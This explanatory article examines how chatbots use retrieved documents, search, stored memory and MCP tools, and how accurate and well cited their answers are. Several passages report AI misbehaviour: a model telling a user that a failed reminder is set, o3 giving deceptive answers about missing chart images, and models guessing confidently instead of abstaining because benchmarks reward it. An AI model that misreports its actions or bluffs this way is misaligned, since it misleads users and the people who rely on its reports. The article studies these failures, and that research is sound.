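# Chatbots connected to documents, search, memory and tools: how reliable their answers are and how users judge them

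## How a chatbot uses documents, search, memory and tools

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini combines a large language model with ordinary software that carries messages between the model and the user. The model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The first chatbots to reach a mass audience, in 2022 and 2023, answered mostly from what the model had learned in training. Most chatbots now also read documents, search the web, save facts about their users and operate other software, such as calendars and databases.

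Documents, search, memory and tools are engineered quite differently, but they all supply the model with text. Before each answer, the surrounding software assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. It consists of instructions from the company running the product, the conversation so far, and any documents, saved facts or tool results the software has fetched. The model then writes a continuation of that text, without any change to its training. Correct and outdated information, such as a shop's closing time, both appear as words in the context, and often little in those words shows which is which.

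Take an everyday question: "When does the museum close this Sunday?" Suppose the woman asking it is spending a December weekend in York, and means a museum there that closes at 4 p.m. on winter Sundays. An old web page still lists 5 p.m. The chatbot has a saved note that she lives in Leeds. It also has access to her calendar, where Sunday's entry reads "museum with Dad, York". (The museum and its hours are invented.)

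### Answering from training alone

A language model is trained in two main stages. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that in pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large body of existing writing, which includes errors and outdated statements and ends at a fixed date called the knowledge cutoff. Fine-tuning, typically with human ratings of the model's answers, then makes it more likely to follow instructions. Neither stage gives the model a list of checked facts to look things up in. Given the words "Adam Kalai was born on", it produces a date because dates follow such words in the text it learned from.

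OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the explanation is statistical, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, work it out formally. They assume training text with no errors in it at all, and compare two tasks: writing a valid statement, and sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Their theorem then ties the tasks together:

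error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The sorting error is the share of mistakes on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which should be small after pre-training. Spelling follows patterns, so sorting is easy and the bound is low. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, there is no pattern to infer it from, so sorting is little better than a coin toss. Since there are also 364 wrong dates for the right one, the bound climbs toward 1. In a simplified setting, the theory also implies that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

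This concerns models fresh from pre-training. Later training reduces such errors and could also teach *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that the information is missing. But most of the popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. If a wrong answer lost L points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1+L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up with models that guess because they choose and tune them by the penalty-free scores. They also argue that search does not remove the incentive, because some questions have no answer to be found.

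Training covers some facts poorly, such as when a particular museum closes on a particular Sunday in December. Many museums close at five, so a chatbot is likely to produce "5 p.m." whatever this museum's hours are. It also can't learn from training which date "this Sunday" refers to or which museum the user means.

### Retrieval from documents and the web

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, means fetching documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model to answer from. The documents may be a hospital's guidelines, a file that the user has uploaded or the whole web. An *AI search* product searches the web and writes one answer from the results, usually with links. Examples are ChatGPT's search feature and Google's *AI Overview*, an AI-written summary that appears above the ordinary search results. Google tells website owners that its AI features find pages through the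 same core ranking systems as the rest of its search engine.

The chatbot first rewrites the user's question, because the user's own words often make a poor search query. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page from August 2026, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the first results and may then send narrower queries. A researcher's question about cancer drugs that target the molecule CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google sends several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, one query might cover herbicides and another ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Rewriting can also introduce errors. If a user wants a museum's Sunday hours, the rewrite could name the wrong city or omit "Sunday", and the chatbot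 might then give the hours for a different museum or the wrong day even if every later step worked perfectly.

The search engine returns a ranked list, and software selects the pages or passages that go into the context, which can be a small share of the results. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their models five text snippets per question for one set of questions, and capped every context at 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The museum's notice about winter hours could rank below the outdated page and be left out. Or the software could keep the paragraph on weekday hours and leave out the line on Sundays.

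The model then reads what is left. Joren and colleagues call a context *sufficient* if it contains enough information to answer the question. Formally, a context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend.

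Context can be sufficient under this definition even if it is false. A page that lists "Sundays: 5 p.m." is sufficient context for the museum question even though it is years out of date, and a model that reads it correctly will give the user the wrong hours. Joren and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the definition because a chatbot in use has no answer key to compare with. They think a model should ideally answer correctly when the context and its own knowledge together are enough, and otherwise abstain or ask for more information.

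Retrieval may also return both pages, the old one with 5 p.m. and the new notice with 4 p.m. This is a *knowledge conflict*, a disagreement between two sources in the context, or between the context and what the model learned in training. A date on the notice might resolve it. Without a date, Joren and colleagues would class the context as insufficient because the two pages contradict each other.

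The model can still make errors when it writes the answer. It may drop a qualifier such as "in winter", or fill a gap in the page with something from its training that reads just as smoothly. The last step is attaching citations. Some systems have the model insert a source marker as it writes each sentence, and others match finished sentences to pages afterwards. Either method can link to the wrong page, such as the museum's ticket shop, which doesn't list opening hours.

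### Conversation history and stored memory

The simplest kind of memory is the conversation itself. With each new message, the software also sends the earlier ones, including the chatbot's own answers, and shortens or drops the oldest if the conversation becomes too long to fit. If the chatbot wrote "5 p.m." ten minutes ago, the context now contains one more piece of text supporting 5 p.m.

*Stored memory* consists of facts about a user that a chatbot saves from past conversations and adds to later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's version has changed over two years. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a conversation, relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and identifies what may be useful later. In June 2026, it began rolling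 out a system that builds on that process. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can now also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Only some remembered details re-enter the context. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the product looks for relevant details only when they are likely to improve a response. These details may shape the answer directly or the search that comes before it. If ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may respond to a request for nearby restaurants by searching for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

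That is convenient when the note is right, but notes can go out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user at home in California asks for take-out that is still open, and the chatbot, using a note about a finished trip, recommends places that serve food at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore. Dreaming addresses this by rewriting notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Presumably it could also record a trip as having happened when the user had cancelled it without telling the chatbot. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, so a wrong note can remain after the chat is gone.

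The museum question shows a different failure. The note that the user lives in Leeds is still correct, but she is somewhere else this weekend. If the chatbot includes "Leeds" in the query, the search may return an official, up-to-date page with correct hours for a museum she doesn't plan to visit.

### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A *tool call* is a structured request from the model to outside software, whose result the chatbot adds to the context. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says that a model without tools suggests steps for the user to carry out. A chatbot with a calendar tool can check the calendar itself.

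Chatbots commonly connect to outside tools and data through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, because one plug works with many devices. In MCP's terms (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server is a program that offers data or tools, for instance on behalf of a calendar company. The host is the application the user interacts with, and a client is the connector inside the host that communicates with the server. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers.

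Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that governs tool calls, describes the exchange between client and server. The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. A weather tool, for example, takes a city name or zip code. The model chooses a tool based on its description and the conversation, and fills in the inputs, such as "New York" for the location. The client sends the request to the server and passes the reply (72°F, partly cloudy) to the model, which writes an answer for the user.

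With the museum question, the model can go wrong when it chooses a tool. If it searches the web without checking the calendar, the word "York" never enters the context. If it chooses the calendar, it has to turn "this Sunday" into a date. A schema can enforce the date's format, but a correctly formatted date for the wrong Sunday still passes. The calendar then returns an empty list, which is a valid result, and the model may treat it as "no plans" and use Leeds instead.

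Outright failures are easier to catch. When a tool rejects an input, MCP has the server return a message that the model can use to try again, such as a note that a departure date must be in the future. The model may still misreport a failure to the user. For example, if she also asks for a reminder at three o'clock and the call fails, the model might tell her that the reminder is set.

The model has more to do in longer tasks. Since its July 2026 version, the protocol has had no session to let a server connect one call with the next. A shopping tool, for example, returns a code for the basket, and the model must copy that code correctly into every later call.

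### What users see and what they do not

Links are the most visible sign that a chatbot has used outside sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined nine chatbots in July 2025 for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* and found references within the answer text in all nine. Six also used a sidebar, five used a footer, and seven showed a preview when the pointer rested on a reference. A label such as "searched the web" may also tell the user that a search took place. ChatGPT has a Sources button as well, but its list mixes cited pages with other relevant links, so a listed page may not have contributed to the answer.

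The display is less complete for memory. Below a response, ChatGPT may show a past chat or saved note that contributed to it. OpenAI warns that this list may not include every factor that shaped the response, and the list disappears when the user shares the conversation through a link. For tools, the Model Context Protocol recommends that applications mark when a tool is in use, show the user its inputs before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. The specification uses "should" rather than "must" for these measures, so whether an application includes them depends largely on its developer.

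Usually, the woman in York sees "5 p.m.", a link and perhaps a label. She does not see the rewritten query, the pages that the software discarded, the calendar's raw output or, if the display omits it, the note about Leeds. Some products let users open a log of the steps, though even a log may be a summary. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to click the links and check important information in more than one place. OpenAI likewise suggests opening a cited source to see whether it supports the answer and when its publisher last updated it. These checks would catch an old page with a date on it, but they would not reveal a winter notice that the software left out.

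### Accuracy, citations, trust and reliance

*Accuracy* is whether the answer is true. *Citation support*, which research papers also call grounding or fidelity, is whether the cited page contains what the sentence beside the citation states. An answer can have one without the other. Suppose a museum closes at 4 p.m., but an outdated page lists the closing time as 5 p.m. A chatbot that answers "5 p.m." and cites that page is wrong, even though the page fully supports its answer. If it answers "4 p.m." but links to the museum's ticket shop, which doesn't list the closing time, the answer is accurate but unsupported.

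A *faithful citation* points to a source that the model used to produce its answer. Suppose the model produces "4 p.m." from its training, and the software then finds a page that lists 4 p.m. and attaches it. The answer is true and the page supports it, but the citation is unfaithful because the page played no part in producing the answer. The user still gets the right time, but she also gets a wrong impression of how the chatbot arrived at it. She can hardly detect this on her own, since the answer and its link look the same either way.

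*Trust* is a user's stated belief that an answer or a system is reliable, and *reliance* is acting on an answer. Someone may say in a survey that he does not trust chatbots, yet rely on one for a museum's closing time because looking it up himself is too much trouble. If the time is wrong and he arrives after the museum has closed, his acceptance of the wrong answer is *overreliance*. *Underreliance* is rejecting a correct answer, as when a visitor reads that the museum closes at 4 p.m., assumes the chatbot is mistaken and arrives too late.

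*Calibration* is how closely a user's estimate of a chatbot's reliability matches its actual reliability. A person who expects nine in ten answers to be right when only seven in ten are is poorly calibrated, even if a particular answer is correct. Calibration can also differ by subject. The same person might judge the chatbot's reliability on history fairly accurately but trust its answers about opening hours far too much.

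## Why added context can improve answers and still mislead people

A chatbot that can search the web will correctly answer some questions that it couldn't answer from training alone, such as when a museum closes this Sunday. But it may also mislead more people than it did before it could search. Two calculations show how both can happen at once.

### Accuracy with and without sufficient context

The first calculation splits a chatbot's accuracy by whether the context contains enough information to answer the question:

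P(correct) = P(sufficient) × P(correct | sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(correct | insufficient)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(correct | sufficient) is the share of questions with sufficient context that the model answers correctly. As an invented example, suppose a search finds sufficient context for 60% of questions, and the model answers 85% of those and 40% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 67%.

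Better search mainly raises P(sufficient). If that rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy rises to 76%. Even if search found sufficient context every time, accuracy would reach only 85%, because this model is wrong 15% of the time when the context is sufficient. Joren and colleagues found such errors in all the models they tested in 2024. Some arose because the model failed to combine facts that were all in its context. In other cases the source disagreed with the answer key, as an outdated page with the wrong closing time would.

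A better model raises the other two terms because it misreads fewer pages and can do more with an incomplete one. In the same tests, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of that is luck, since a guess on a yes/no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases the model fills the gap with what it learned in training. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context named the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model had to know the role already.

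Finding the right text and using it well aren't fully independent. A better model also writes better search queries, which makes the retrieved text more likely to be enough to answer the question. Fetching more pages makes it more likely that one of them has the answer, but the extra text may distract the model.

More importantly, the formula lumps wrong answers together with "I don't know". Neither is correct, but only a wrong answer can mislead anyone.

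### How many people a chatbot misleads

A chatbot misleads a user when it answers, the answer is wrong and the user accepts it:

P(misled) = P(answers) × P(wrong | answers) × P(user accepts | wrong)

Here is an invented example in which people ask a chatbot 100 questions, first without retrieval and then with it.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 70 | 95 |
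| Share of answers that are wrong | 30% | 15% |
| Correct answers | 49 | about 81 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | about 14 |
| Share of wrong answers that users accept | 40% | 65% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8.4 | about 9.3 |

In this example, retrieval halves the error rate and adds about 32 correct answers, but it misleads slightly more people. It would mislead fewer people than before if users accepted less than about 59% (8.4 / 14.25) of the wrong answers it gives.

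The direction of each change is at least plausible. Joren and colleagues found that models abstain less when given context, so the chatbot answers more questions. Users may accept more of its errors because the answers now come with links, and an error copied from a real page can look more convincing than a guess.

Retrieval can still be the better choice in this example. It lowers the chance that any given answer misleads its reader from 12% to just under 10%. If users accept all the correct answers, retrieval is worse only if misleading one person does about 37 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That seems unlikely for museum hours but might be true for the dose of a dangerous drug.

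A chatbot can also mislead fewer people by declining the questions it is least confident about. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tested this with GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions with a quotation from a web page. On one set of factual questions, human raters judged 80% of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. When the system declined the third of questions it was least confident about, raters judged 90% of the answers it still gave to be plausible and supported. Per 100 questions, good answers fell from 80 to about 60 and poor ones from 20 to about 7. Whether losing those good answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a poor answer does.

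Experiments on models measure how often a model answers and how often it is wrong, while audits of public products mostly measure how often it is wrong. To measure the acceptance rate, researchers need experiments on users, typically ones that show people answers the researchers know to be wrong. Multiplying figures from separate studies is risky because the rates affect one another. For example, retrieval may remove the errors that users would have spotted anyway and leave the subtle ones.

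### Whether people check less as answers improve

The acceptance rate may also rise simply because the chatbot gets better. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI-written draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. A worker who wants to minimise total time should check just long enough that the share of drafts with a missed error falls to

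κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this is 0.85%. The expression doesn't include the AI's error rate. If the AI improves from 30% wrong drafts to 15%, the worker cuts checking from about 18 minutes to 14 and still misses an error in 0.85% of drafts. In the formula for misled users, the share of wrong drafts that the worker accepts doubles from 2.8% to 5.6%, which cancels the improvement. Missed errors become rarer only once the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

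This worker knows the AI's true error rate. A worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are will check less and, if the AI errs often enough, miss ten times as many errors. With the same numbers, the second worker spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted.

Lijo tested the over-trust prediction on an AI reviewer. When the reviewer's instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This is not direct evidence about human users. The general result that over-trust means less checking and more missed errors does not depend on the assumed formula for finding errors, but the exact cancellation does.

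*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a simulation in which better AI reduced overreliance. Its 400 simulated users repeatedly solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and they learn the truth about an answer only by verifying it. The overreliance score counts unchecked acceptance, weighted by how wrong the answer was, so it is close to the share of misled users. On hard tasks, the score fell from 0.38 with a poor AI to 0.16 with a good one. But it rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when users could see others accepting answers unchecked and this made them more likely to do the same. The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about how people decide to check, and only experiments on people can show which is closer to reality.

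### True answers and supported answers

So far "wrong" has meant false, regardless of the citation. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a simple test for whether a citation supports a statement. A page P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". If a page says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968, it supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the reader has to do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues leave the accuracy of the page itself to separate measures of source quality.

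An answer can therefore fall into any of four cells. Three of the examples below are answers from GopherCite. The one about Berlin is an illustration from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024).

| | The cited page supports the answer | The cited page does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Humans use all of their brain. The page debunks the myth that they use only 10%. | Berlin is the capital of Germany. The page is about Berlin's night-life. |
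| **False** | Drinking Red Bull gives you wings. The page reports the company's advertising slogan. | The pubs in a song about a rugby match ran dry on 17 March 1977. The page has the lyrics, which give no date, and the match was in October 1972. |

The model may have picked the nightlife page only because it contains the word "Berlin". A user who checked the link would find nothing about capitals and might doubt a correct answer.

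Answers that are supported but false, like the Red Bull one, are the more dangerous kind, and they aren't always rare. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to attract popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true, so at least 36.9% were supported but false. Ordinary questions would presumably produce far fewer such answers, but part of the cause is general. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source finds plenty of support for the false answer and little or none for the true one.

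A statement that the cited sources don't support may still be true. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's AI Overview told her to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. She couldn't tell from those pages alone whether the advice was bad. Across the study's health questions, support and accuracy were unrelated.

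### The argument that users can check

Companies often respond to worries about errors by pointing to their source links. When Anthropic added web search to Claude, it promised users "direct citations so you can easily fact check sources" (*Claude can now search the web*, 2025). Google told a Munich court in 2026 that users could verify an AI Overview's sources through its links, the German broadcaster DW reported. The court rejected this argument because, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an overview reads as a self-contained answer with no visible warning, so being able to check the sources did not free Google from liability.

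Whatever its legal merits, the argument rests on a factual claim about safety that depends on four conditions: the link exists, the page supports the chatbot's answer, the user opens the page, and the user can judge it. If each condition held for 80% of answers, independently of the others, all four would hold for 41%.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot links its claims to sources by counting the factual statements that have no citation. They have to count statements rather than answers, because an answer with many links may lack the one that matters. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a chatbot was asked how long a character named Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. Its answer had five source markers on the word "novel" and the title, but none on the duration, "three months".

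To check whether a page supports a claim, people, or software tested against people, would apply the "According to P" test to each statement and its page. There is reason to expect failures, because a model that can make a mistake in its answer can make the same kind of mistake in the citation (*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, 2026).

When an answer is wrong, a cited page that doesn't support it can help, because a user who opens the page may notice the error. But if the page supports the wrong answer, as the outdated page supports "5 p.m.", opening it makes the error more convincing. The same is true of what Menick and colleagues call cherry-picked evidence, such as a real study that several later studies failed to replicate.

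Click records are better evidence than surveys of whether users open linked pages, since people may overstate how often they check. In theory, links could make users check more or less often. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that sources make verification easier, which should encourage it. But a user who takes the mere presence of a link as a sign of quality has less reason to click. In Lijo's model, the two effects can cancel exactly. If links halve both the time it takes to find an error and the error rate the user expects, a user who still checks misses as many errors as before.

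To test whether users can judge a cited page, an experiment would show them the page and record whether they correct a wrong answer, including one that the page supports. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found that people who verified the sources got better at telling when to rely on an AI's answer, though some overreliance remained.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps people decide well only insofar as it lets them verify the answer. For example, finding a way through a maze is slow, but checking a highlighted path takes seconds. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain and three were unclear. A quotation that answers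 a simple factual question is one of the rare explanations that work, provided it comes from a trusted source. That condition matters a good deal on the open web, where the user may never have heard of the site. Searching again may not help if it returns the same outdated page.

Among these works, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) provides the best evidence that being able to check an answer helps people judge it. Raters judged factual claims with several kinds of AI assistance. Showing them only the evidence the AI had gathered, alongside search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly. On claims it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that was not statistically significant. No other form of assistance improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. But these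 raters saw the evidence without the AI's verdict, whereas a chatbot's user normally reads the answer first.

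## Experiments on models given retrieved documents

The calculations above used invented figures for how often a chatbot answers and how often it is wrong. Researchers can measure both by asking a model the same questions several times and changing only the documents it reads. They can remove the passage that has the answer, alter a fact in it or surround it with irrelevant passages.

### Accuracy with and without search

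OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) scores the same models on the same requests with web browsing on and off. The requests ask for detailed answers about broad concepts, details about specific things such as people or places, and biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and used its own browser to check them. The table gives the percentage of wrong claims, taken from two charts in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

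| Model | Concepts, off → on | Specific things, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Browsing helped most with biographies. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, since biographies contain many dates and places that the training text may mention only once. There is less to gain on broad concepts, and o4-mini made slightly more errors there with browsing on. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-5 Thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it.

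These figures may make browsing look slightly better than it is, because the grader also searched the web. An error copied from an outdated page could be marked correct if the grader found the same page.

More recent models have scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The last column below shows the share of each model's failures that tools removed.

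| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 16% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |

The scores for the first three models come from R&D World (2026), a trade publication that compiled the developers' own figures, and those for Fable 5.1 come from the blog of the software company Vellum. The better a model did without tools, the less it gained from them, even as a share of the questions it had failed without them. The tools include more than search. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page, describes Anthropic's test of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which could also run code and open pages. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test and used a second model to check every transcript for answers taken from such sites.

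*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different task, in which models had to find and correct false statements in a text. Search results helped weaker models more than stronger ones, but some weaker models with search still did worse than the best models without it.

Search matters far more when the answer is newer than the model's training text. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests models on recent news, and switching search off lowered accuracy by 17 to 74.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Even with search, Gemini 3 Pro answered only 60.5% of the human-checked questions correctly.

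### When the documents lack the answer

A wrong answer may mean that the search missed the right page or that the model misread it. To tell these apart, Joren and colleagues had to label each context as sufficient or insufficient. They labelled 115 contexts by hand, then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro their definition and one worked example. Gemini's labels matched the human ones 93% of the time. Checking whether the text contains the right answer matched 81% of the time and requires an answer key.

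They then applied the automatic labels to 1,452 questions from three existing tests. In FreshQA, whose creators had chosen the supporting pages by hand, 77% of contexts were sufficient. About 44% were sufficient in the other two, HotpotQA and Musique, where many questions require the model to combine several facts.

The hand-labelled questions give the cleanest view of what the models did. All three models in this table date from mid-2024.

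| Model | Context | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Claude rarely gave a wrong answer when the context contained the right one, but it answered more than a third of questions wrongly when the context was insufficient. On the three larger tests, all three models correctly answered many more of the questions with insufficient context. When models lacked the answer, though, they tended to give a wrong one more often than they declined, especially if the question required combining several facts.

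Retrieval also made the models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident.

A model can reasonably abstain less often when given documents, because they contain the answers to many of the questions, but it matters whether its extra answers are correct. Mistral 7B, a small open model, declined 29.8% of the Musique questions without documents and 11.8% with them. Retrieval made its answers much more accurate, raising the share of questions it answered correctly from 6.6% to 28.8%, but the share it answered wrongly fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%.

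Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral to decline questions by changing the answer to "I don't know" in a fifth of the training examples. The training backfired, with the retrained model declining only 1–2% of the Musique questions and getting about 75% wrong.

Another remedy is to decline to answer whenever the context is insufficient, but how well this works depends on the model. On the 52 hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, this rule would have prevented 21 of Gemini's wrong answers but lost 5 correct ones. For GPT-4o, it would have prevented 8 wrong answers and lost 12 correct ones. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate, and declining only when the two together predicted an error. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%.

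Why does a model answer when it lacks the information? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten small open models. Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every word it could write. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best-scoring word that would begin an answer with the best-scoring word that would begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure":

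Δ = (top score among answering words) − (top score among abstaining words)

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. This leaning matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions these were. But it was still zero or more for 27% of them, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model. The early layers of the network increased the tendency to answer, and parts of the later layers reduced it, often by too little. A small add-on program that read the relevant parts of the network chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning did. This suggests that, at least in small models, part of the problem is failing to act on information the model already has.

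Larger models have improved at this, but unevenly. When OpenAI asked models about charts but removed the images, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking did so 9% of the time. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which includes ill-posed and unanswerable questions. GPT-5 Thinking recognised 53% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 44% for o3. A newer model may also decline less often. Anthropic found that, without documents, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

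### One trusted source compared with Google results

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, varied the source of the documents instead. They built chatbots that used Japan's Cancer Information Service (a website that medical professionals write and review), the top ten Google results, or no documents. Each version ran on both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In mid-2024 they asked all six chatbots the same 62 questions in Japanese. The cancer website covered half of these questions.

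A response counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, false information, or an unproven claim that could cause medical harm. For example, when asked which mushroom was most effective against cancer, GPT-4 named the turkey tail mushroom both with Google results and without any documents. The last column below shows the number of hallucinations divided by the number of answers given.

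| Source | Model | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer website | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| None | GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% |

The website's chatbots were by far the safest, partly because they declined all 31 questions that the site didn't cover. The same caution led GPT-4 to decline 9 of the 31 questions that the site did cover.

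On the 31 questions outside the cancer website, Google results made the chatbots answer less often without making their answers more accurate, although on average across all questions they appeared to be a modest improvement on no documents. With Google results, GPT-4 answered 16 of the 31 questions and hallucinated in 6 of those answers (38%). Without documents, it answered all 31 and hallucinated in 11 (35%). GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 11 of 22 answers (50%) with Google results and in 10 of 31 (32%) without documents. Good pages were probably scarcest for these questions, such as which mushroom fights cancer.

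The numbers are small, and one reviewer classified most of the responses. The researchers also work for the centre that runs the cancer website, and they checked factual errors against that site as well as medical guidelines, which would tend to favour the chatbots that quoted it. Still, that alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 hallucinations in 22 answers and 8 in 30. Both models are now several generations old, and a newer one may well judge a dubious page better.

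### When a document contradicts the model or another document

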